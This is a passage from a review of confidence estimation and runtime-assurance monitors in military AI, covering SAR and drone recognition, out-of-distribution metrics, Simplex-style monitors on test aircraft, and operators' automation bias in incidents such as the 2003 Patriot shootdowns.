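Synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground at night and through cloud, is a standard sensor for target recognition. Researchers have mostly used MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles released in the late 1990s, on which networks now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that high scores on MSTAR do not show that the problem is solved, because its images were taken in ideal conditions. It offers a larger set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain.

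Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how far these scores depend on the vehicles. A network trained and tested on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The background in the training images evidently resembles that in the test images. On the newer set, a network trained on images from two simple kinds of terrain was 97% accurate in those terrains and 23% accurate in three others. Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy in the other three to 31%. Pre-training on a large collection of radar images did not solve the problem.

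Shaya also varied the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down on the vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. In another experiment, the training set included 30 vehicle types at the test angle and ten others only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised 69% of the images of the 30 types but only 9% of those of the other ten, and it misidentified almost 90% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. Accuracy had been 22% when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, so adding such images for 30 types made the network worse at recognising the other ten.

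Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show how high the network's confidence scores were when it gave the wrong name. Shaya's suggested remedy does not need a score. Software can compare the radar's known angle with that of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This would catch cases where the library lacks images of a vehicle at one angle, but not cases where it has no images of the vehicle at all.

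### Infrared and drone detection

Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this threshold is harsh for people seen from a drone in infrared, who may be only a few pixels wide. If the true box is 4 by 12 pixels and the detector's box is shifted two pixels sideways and one vertically, the IoU is 0.30, so the detection counts as wrong. The same shift on a 32 by 96 pixel box gives an IoU of 0.87.

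Of the detections that failed the IoU test and had no other person nearby to cause ambiguity, 84% passed a test using a distance measure that does not penalise small targets. Training the detector to match its confidence to the IoU test made its calibration worse. In the images with the lowest contrast, the error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. The right definition of a correct detection depends on the use. A box two pixels off is good enough to draw an operator's attention to a person, but perhaps not to aim anything, so a requirement for calibrated scores means little unless it specifies the intended use.

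*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a drone detector that combines a colour camera with a thermal one, each with its own evidential network. The combined detector located drones better than either camera alone, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.057. The detector was meant to withhold its output whenever its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.05 upwards, but in three of the four ways of combining the cameras, the uncertainty never rose above 0.046 on the frames where it mattered, so the safeguard never operated. In the fourth, it operated but did not improve the results.

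The low average error also hid a serious problem with false alarms. The test data contained about 73 frames with a drone for every frame without one, so a detector that always reported a drone would be right almost 99% of the time. In the frames without a drone, the combined detector reported one 31% of the time, compared with 6% for the colour camera alone and 11% for the thermal camera alone. This happens because the design treats a camera that detects nothing as having no information, not as evidence that the sky is empty, so its result cannot offset a false alarm from the other camera. The average also hid poor calibration in the hardest cases, when the drone and its background looked about equally warm and the ECE was at least 0.14 for every version.

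Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is also working on drone detection. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) use drone detection to illustrate a proposal for grading the trustworthiness of AI systems that act in the physical world. They generate synthetic images, controlling the type of drone, terrain, weather, time of day and distractions such as birds. They then measure uncertainty, mainly with ensembles, generate more images like those that caused the most uncertainty, and retrain the detector. In preliminary results, the detector is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high.

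The finding is encouraging but limited. Darling and colleagues give no figures and do not establish which features of a scene cause the uncertainty or how much of it should trigger an alert. Their method finds gaps only where members of the ensemble disagree, so it would miss a drone that every member mistakes for a bird. Darling and colleagues also suggest that a requirement might limit uncertainty to 0.3 in specified weather. Suttorp and colleagues' detector would easily meet that limit on most frames, including many of its false alarms. Such a requirement also needs to limit how often the detector is wrong when its uncertainty is low.

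The US-UK programme DAIS used evidential networks to flag unfamiliar inputs, and extended its work to systems that reason with explicit rules so that their answers come with confidence bounds. Its published summary gives no error rates. The summary does report that accuracy rose when the system deferred uncertain cases, but this is weak evidence because any confidence score somewhat better than random will produce such a gain. A certifying authority would want the whole risk-coverage curve, measured on military images.

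### How researchers score out-of-distribution detectors

Researchers usually rate an out-of-distribution detector by its AUROC, where random guessing scores 50%. This measure covers all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. In *Open Horizons* (2025), two detectors using the same network had almost the same AUROC, 87.7% and 88.0%. When their thresholds were set to reject 95% of unfamiliar images, one detector also rejected 52% of familiar images and the other rejected 38%.

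The same name can refer to different measures. *SASep* (2025) defines the false positive rate at 95% as the share of unfamiliar objects that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Open Horizons* instead fixes the rate for unfamiliar images, so a buyer comparing the two figures could be comparing missed decoys with unnecessary referrals. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and names correctly when it wrongly accepts 5% of unfamiliar ones, which is closer to what an authority needs.

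The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. One detector in *SphOR* (2025) had an AUROC of 99.1% on the easiest of five datasets and 84.1% on the hardest. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs in a test of a tank recogniser are 900 images of civilian cars and empty ground and 100 images of decoy tanks, and the detector's AUROC is 99% on the first group and 55% on the second. The overall AUROC is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 55% = 94.6%. That looks good, although the detector is hardly better than chance on the decoys, which are what an opponent would use.

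An unseen variant of a known vehicle poses a different problem, because the recogniser may still identify it correctly, in which case a detector that rejects the variant discards a correct answer. MSTAR has long included a test of whether recognisers can still name such variants, using different versions of the BMP2 infantry vehicle and the T72 tank. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes this test among its test conditions.

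Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured how often this happens. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), they trained networks on simulated radar images of MSTAR vehicles with heavy added noise. A detector flagged any image whose features were unusually far from those of the training images. The table gives the range of results for four of the networks.

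| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at a steeper angle (114 images) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects, or pure noise | 100% | not applicable |

The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, neither of which a radar would produce. It also flagged many simulated images that the networks classified correctly. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, and rejecting its 109 flagged images would have discarded about 87 correct answers. However, among real images at familiar angles, the same network correctly classified 92% of the images the detector accepted and only 78% of those it flagged. That difference might justify referring flagged images, but it does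 not show that accepted images are safe to act on. The least accurate network misclassified 24% of the images the detector accepted.

### Deliberate interference

None of these experiments tested shifts designed to deceive the network. An opponent can look for inputs that the recogniser gets wrong with high confidence. Rabanser showed that someone with access to the model can also lower its confidence scores for chosen inputs while it remains accurate. Interference can therefore cause a wrongful strike or make a system defer so often that it is useless.

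Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images. They found that only one model had been tested against deliberate attacks and that none of the papers reported a calibration measure. Results for cloud or blur should not be used to estimate the effect of an attack, because an attacker deliberately targets a network's weaknesses.

### Confidence reported by language models

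Armed forces now use large language models to support decisions. Engineers can estimate such a model's confidence by having it state a figure with its answer, such as "90% sure", or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The stated figure is generated text, so it needs checking against questions with known answers, like any other score. Agreement measures consistency, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. In Derner's robot tests, the repeated answers were often unanimous, so agreement could not be used to rank them by risk.

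Those tests used short instructions, and calibration may be harder in intelligence work. When an officer asks whether a convoy is preparing to attack, nobody knows the answer yet. Engineers can calibrate the model only on past events, some of which may appear in its training data. The model would then be more accurate on those events than on new ones, so its calibrated confidence would be too high for new events.

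### From the laboratory to the field

A laboratory experiment can disprove a general claim. The results with artificial cloud, for example, show that developers cannot assume that confidence will fall as far as accuracy does, or that a model well calibrated on familiar images will stay well calibrated when conditions change. Experiments can also identify causes, because researchers can change one condition and hold the others fixed, as Shaya did with the background.

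Experiments with artificial changes cannot give the error rate for a particular operation. Researchers choose how thick the artificial cloud is, for example, and a squadron may meet similar cloud often or rarely. Real changes can also be milder. Lehmann and colleagues cite tests in which a change of place, sensor or period reduced performance by roughly 15 to 20%, far less than the heavy artificial cloud in their own experiments did. Roschewitz and colleagues used real shifts because findings from artificial shifts do not always apply to real ones.

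There is even less military evidence. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates and handling unfamiliar targets as future work. Public radar images show either a few military vehicles from the 1990s or civilian ones, and the drone videos almost always contain a drone. A force could learn more from a modest trial of its own. It would fly the sensor over vehicles and decoys left out of the training set, at angles missing from the library, and record every score alongside the true answer. The trial would not cover decoys that the opponent has not yet built.

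## Demonstrations of systems with a monitor that can take over

A force cannot test a recogniser against decoys that do not exist yet, but engineers can limit the harm from a wrong output. In runtime assurance, a learned component acts while a runtime monitor, which is simpler and conventionally verified software, checks for danger and can switch control to a safe backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system took over from a human pilot in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. NASA credits the system with saving nine lives since the US Air Force began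 fitting it to F-16s in 2014.

The system would have worked the same way with a neural network at the controls, because it depends only on where the aircraft is heading. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a large part of the appeal, since engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the component it monitors, and need not verify it again when that component changes, for example through retraining. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the component itself. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies this monitoring approach to neural flight controllers, whose complexity can make them difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria.

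### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, began as a proposal for safely testing new controllers and updating control software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

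Suppose a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 10 metres of the runway centreline, and the backup brakes the aircraft to a stop.

1. Engineers define the limits, here 10 metres either side of the line.
2. They work out the safe region, which contains the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft within the limits. It is smaller than the permitted area. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can save it.
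3. Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the aircraft would stop if the backup took over now.
4. If that point is about to cross the limit, the monitor switches to the backup.
5. Once the danger has passed, the network may get control back, under conditions set in advance.

The switching condition depends on the time needed to recover. Let $v$ be the aircraft's speed, $a$ its braking deceleration, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act and $\theta$ the angle between its heading and the centreline. If it rolls straight ahead, its sideways drift before stopping is

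$$d = \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin\theta$$

At 25 knots (12.9 metres a second), with a deceleration of 2 m/s², a delay of half a second and a heading 3 degrees off, the aircraft drifts 2.5 metres further sideways before it stops. The monitor must therefore switch when the aircraft is 7.5 metres from the centreline. At half the speed the drift is 0.7 metres, so the network can keep control until the aircraft is 9.3 metres from the centreline.

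These figures are only as accurate as the model of the aircraft. If the runway is wet and the brakes work half as well, the drift at 25 knots is 4.7 metres. An aircraft that starts braking at 7.5 metres then stops about 12 metres from the centreline, even though the monitor worked as designed. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst braking they expect, but the monitor will then intervene more often on dry days. The monitor can also calculate the range of states the aircraft might reach, a technique called reachability analysis. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes versions fast enough to run during operation.

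The backup is usually simple because engineers have to prove in advance that it is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural controllers for groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

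Returning control to the network is difficult because, if this happens as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, the network could steer straight out again and the two controllers would keep alternating. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in traditional Simplex the backup stays in control forever, and that there is little research on switching back. A permanent switch is acceptable for an aircraft that has stopped on a taxiway, but it could end a drone's mission after one gust of wind. One solution is to return control only when the aircraft is well inside the boundary, for instance within 5 metres of the centreline instead of 7.5, and there is some evidence that the cause has gone. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network during operation after an unsafe command, so its earlier test statistics no longer apply.

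### Physical limits and confidence

A monitor can check several things besides position. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation by an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, lists the machine-learning component's inputs, internal activity and outputs, and the state of the whole system.

Checks on the system's state enforce physical limits, such as a minimum height or a geofence (a boundary the aircraft may not cross). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) studied the hazards of a neural autopilot flying in formation, with runtime assurance to prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. Such checks catch a dangerous error whatever caused it, and engineers can often prove that the backup will work from inside the safe region. However, the monitor acts only when the danger is close.

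Checks on confidence or on the operational design domain can give an earlier warning, while the aircraft is still on the centreline. There is no comparable proof for these checks, because confidence scores can stay high when accuracy falls and engineers cannot list every operating condition.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, combine both kinds of check for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting an undetected pedestrian, and trace its causes to measurable conditions: rain, fog, lighting, road surface and speed. They then turn this fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. Experts set the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. The network also includes the object detector's uncertainty, estimated with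 Monte Carlo dropout, and measures of how well the training data and tests covered the relevant situations. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions and the network calculates a confidence value.

Suppose the tables give a 95% chance that detection is adequate on a dry day with low model uncertainty, and a 60% chance in heavy rain with high uncertainty. When it starts to rain, the confidence value falls even if the detector's own scores do not, which is an advantage over using the scores alone. But the value depends on the probabilities in the tables, and few experts could justify choosing 60% rather than 75%.

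Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator with changing weather. They do not say how low the value must fall before the car should stop, or how often low values coincided with missed pedestrians. The limits they learned from simulation data also need checking, because a car at 60 km/h in light rain would be both inside and outside the operational design domain. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another, for the same light and visibility, allows speeds above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy.

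### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a learned component fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the misses are independent of the failures' causes, a failure gets past the monitor once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor. With a failure rate $\lambda$, a share $c$ of failures that defeat both and a share $m$ of the others that the monitor misses, the rate of uncaught failures is

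$$\lambda\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,] = \frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01}{1{,}000} = \frac{0.208}{1{,}000}$$

or about 1 in 4,800 hours, 21 times as often as the independent figure. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures improves this only to about 1 in 5,000. Reducing the shared causes from a fifth to a hundredth improves it to about 1 in 50,000.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the number of shared failures. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists centreline markings that are obscured or not visible among the causes of a taxiing aircraft leaving its path. A monitor that uses a conventional vision program to detect the same markings could fail at the same time as the network, even though the two programs share no code.

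The share of failures that get past the monitor is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, engineers would have to observe 299 failures, and the monitor would have to catch every one. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that takes about 300,000 hours. Engineers can provoke failures much faster by damaging the component on purpose, but those failures may not have the causes that matter in service.

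### Taxiing and collision avoidance

Engineers at Collins Aerospace provoked failures in this way for Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Collins Aerospace, the first demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images to guide the steering.

Cofer's presentation describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred monitor uses GPS velocity. The second uses conventional computer vision to find the centreline, and the third, an inertial system, is used if neither of the others is available. Software selects the estimate with the highest confidence and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down reduces unnecessary stops because it shortens the stopping distance and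 gives the network time to improve its estimate. The engineers generated the selection and switching software from formal specifications, with a proof that it is correct.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. Cofer's team used it to help the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This is a sensible use of a confidence estimate because, if the estimate is wrong, the physical limits still apply and the aircraft brakes again.

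For the test, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the switching works, but it reveals little about common causes of failure, since the angle of the sun does not affect GPS. Cofer does not report how many runs the team made, how often the monitors intervened or how many interventions were unnecessary.

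The monitors also depend on one another. The vision estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial system starts from the better of the two. If the vision program follows the wrong line, its error could spread to the GPS position and the inertial system. If an enemy jams GPS while the markings are hidden, only the inertial system remains. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in its acceleration measurements causes a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds, which equals the largest offset allowed for the uncrewed aircraft in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).

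The programme's next demonstration was of in-flight collision avoidance. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a neural planner and a conventional backup planner that each propose a route around another aircraft. A selector predicts both routes and checks whether they keep enough distance. The scenarios included various encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. A separate mathematical analysis found a real defect in the neural planner, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The selector is there to catch such a plan, but it needs the other aircraft's position. The design gets this from ADS-B, a signal that aircraft use to broadcast their own position and that an enemy aircraft would have no reason to send.

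### Fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test autonomy. In 2023, it flew in the first dogfight between a human and an AI (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025). In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while AI flew it against a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). His presence shows how much the service trusted the combination of the AI, the people on board and the safeguards, but it does not establish a failure rate for the AI.

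In April 2026, the X-62 VISTA completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The AI used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, notes that the Air Force revealed the tests only in August. The article includes a photograph of two people leaving for one of the missions, so the aircraft evidently had a crew.

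A parallel programme tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions these rules but does not report what the limits were, how often the rules took effect or whether they ever failed. It also omits how many intercepts the AI attempted and whether the crew ever took over. Even if every attempt succeeded without help, 27 independent successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10.5%, at 95% confidence. If the intercepts within each flight succeed or fail together, eight flights without a failure show only that it is below about 31%, at the same confidence.

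DARPA and the Air Force have since moved to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying a jet fitted with a kit called VENOM, which connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot aboard monitors the AI and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The modifications began two years before the first flight (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

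DARPA says the switch that lets a pilot take over ensures a safe environment for experiments, but it mentions no automatic monitor. It doesn't report how many flights took place, how often pilots took over or how quickly they can do so. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and reach the switch, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels half a kilometre in that time. The results also apply only to aircraft with a pilot aboard, although DARPA intends the work to support uncrewed ones. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range and that combat beyond visual range comes next.

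Dassault Aviation announced on 22 September 2026 that it had flown two AI algorithms on a Rafale fighter. Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* reports that Dassault's engineers wrote one and that the company developed the other with the electronics manufacturer Thales. To assess the algorithms, a certification authority would need to know whether they could move the controls, what could override them and how often it did. Without those facts, the trials are evidence that the software can run on a Rafale in flight, but they cannot support a claim that the software is safe.

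### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor that intervenes too often can be dangerous, because an aircraft that stops on a runway without reason may be in the path of another one landing. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. It will raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If the component really fails once in 1,000 hours, more than 99% of the interventions will be unnecessary. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the monitor acts, but each extra check leaves less time to recover. It helps more to limit the intervention itself. The taxi demonstration slowed the aircraft before stopping it, and Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change the controller's command only as much as safety requires.

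A refuelling boom can back off and a taxiing aircraft can stop, but some missions have no safe state to return to. A drone flying low to avoid radar can climb away from a hill, but the climb may expose it to a missile. Withholding fire is not safe either when a missile is approaching a ship. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that runtime assurance is not always appropriate, and NASA researchers working on autonomous aircraft also ask when safety should take priority over the mission. If both actions can kill, a monitor has no safe backup to switch to, and designers have to compare the consequences of the two errors.

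### Whether the target is the right one

A monitor for physical limits can stop a weapon from leaving its assigned area, firing after a deadline or flying too close to a hospital whose position it has stored, but it cannot detect that a target is an ambulance rather than a missile launcher. In the X-62A tests, the aircraft could have intercepted the wrong jet while the rules kept it within its limits.

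A monitor that checks the target's identity would need to recognise targets. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For target recognition, they probably cannot. They could add a second recogniser that uses a different sensor, such as radar alongside an infrared camera, and withhold fire unless both agree. This would catch some mistakes, but the second recogniser would be another learned component with an uncertain error rate, and an opponent could try to fool both at once with a decoy that has the right shape, a metal skin and a heater.

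## How operators use machine confidence in experiments and in incidents

When two recognisers disagree, or a score falls between the thresholds for acting and withholding, many designs refer the case to a person. This helps only if people do better than the machine on those cases. In the Pentagon data on Maven that Air Force Times cites, human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, compared with Maven's 60%, but the analysts' figure is an average, and the cases a system refers are harder than average. Fog that lowers the machine's score, for example, also obscures the operator's view.

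Suppose the machine is right on 60% of the cases it refers to an operator, and the operator working alone is right on 55%. Handing those cases over lowers accuracy, even if the operator does far better on ordinary ones. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 82% of the time (1 − 0.40 × 0.45), but the operator would reach that figure only by always knowing which of the two to believe.

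People can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it more than its reliability warrants. It can cause errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust.

### Advice on friendly and enemy aircraft

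In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested, which conveyed confidence in its general record rather than a score on one output.

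Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Participants' experience made more difference. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Participants who got every practice round right switched less often than those who got them all wrong.

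Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. In this experiment the advice was randomly right half the time, however the adviser was described. Trusting the "extensively tested" adviser more would be sensible in service, but here it could not improve anyone's accuracy.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. They compared results from the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for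 a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched almost equally often for both.

Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians also took the test three years earlier and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is more common than automation bias. The 45% figure may be misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The published total of 516 is close to that, so it probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

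A very good recogniser may make its operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### A score on each answer

Displayed confidence can change which advice people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for the users. In another experiment, by Rechkemmer and Yin, stated confidence affected what users believed, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on what they accepted. Operators of a target recogniser often have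 had little chance to observe how accurate it is.

People are also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty is high, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found in an experiment with about 208 participants. The difference was about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (partial eta squared 0.12, meaning the AI's certainty explained 12% of the variation not explained by other factors). Whether the advice was correct had a smaller effect (0.03). Adding an explanation of the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. A commander who treats the operator's confidence as independent of the machine's may therefore count the same evidence twice.

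In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They had been told that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by copying every answer. Explanations made them more confident but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so these figures are rough. However, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, who found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

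The same paper cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves relied on AI more rationally, and the joint results improved. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that teams answering questions with AI help missed only 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But they abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one, and missed correct help 64.5% of the time when one AI confirmed their own wrong answer. Two recognisers trained on the same images could mislead an operator in this way, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

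### Percentages, bands, words or a bare referral

These experiments do not directly compare the main kinds of display, so the evidence for each is indirect. A percentage lets an operator adjust when the base rate or the consequences of an error change, but it can look more precise than the calibration data justify. Bands such as Reed's link the display to an action, but they also hide differences, since matches at 76% and 94% fall into the same band.

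Words are the riskiest way to express confidence if nobody has defined them. In an experiment described in Heuer's chapter on probability, 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases from intelligence reports. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on other expressions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises research in which hedged wording lowered acceptance without raising accuracy, so users must have doubted right answers along with wrong ones.

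If a system marks a case "refer" without showing its own answer, the operator's judgement stays independent, but the operator loses valuable help if the machine's answer is usually better. In the study with 27 participants, people scored nearly 13 points lower before they saw the AI's answer than after. If there is time, a system could prompt the operator to answer first and then show its own answer and confidence score. The operators' first answers would also give the force a record of how well they perform unaided.

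### Too little time to check

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice. These rounds had a tighter time limit, but the aircraft were also more heavily hidden and the rounds always came last, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

Real operations can leave less time for checking than any of these designs assumes. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. If checking a target properly takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 63 people. Planners can do much of this checking in advance for fixed sites, but not for targets that move.

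Automation can also remove the people who would have done the checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, one US Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that generative models encourage users to defer to them by producing fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They base this warning on general research into automation bias, not on a study of Maven's users.

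### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot was highly automated, but engineers had written its rules, so the shootdowns were not failures of machine learning. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to faults in the tracking and identification systems. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them worse.

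According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado inquiry, which Horowitz and Kahn cite, the crew saw a symbol on the screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was flying towards them. The aircraft did not answer their identification signal, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry criticised the computer's criteria for such missiles as too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of on recognising false alarms.

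The symbol showed the crew a category but not how often that category was right. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber anti-radiation missiles, broad criteria for identifying the missiles will produce mostly false alarms. A percentage might have made the crew hesitate, but only if engineers had calibrated it for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

More scepticism is not always safer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

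### The school in Minab

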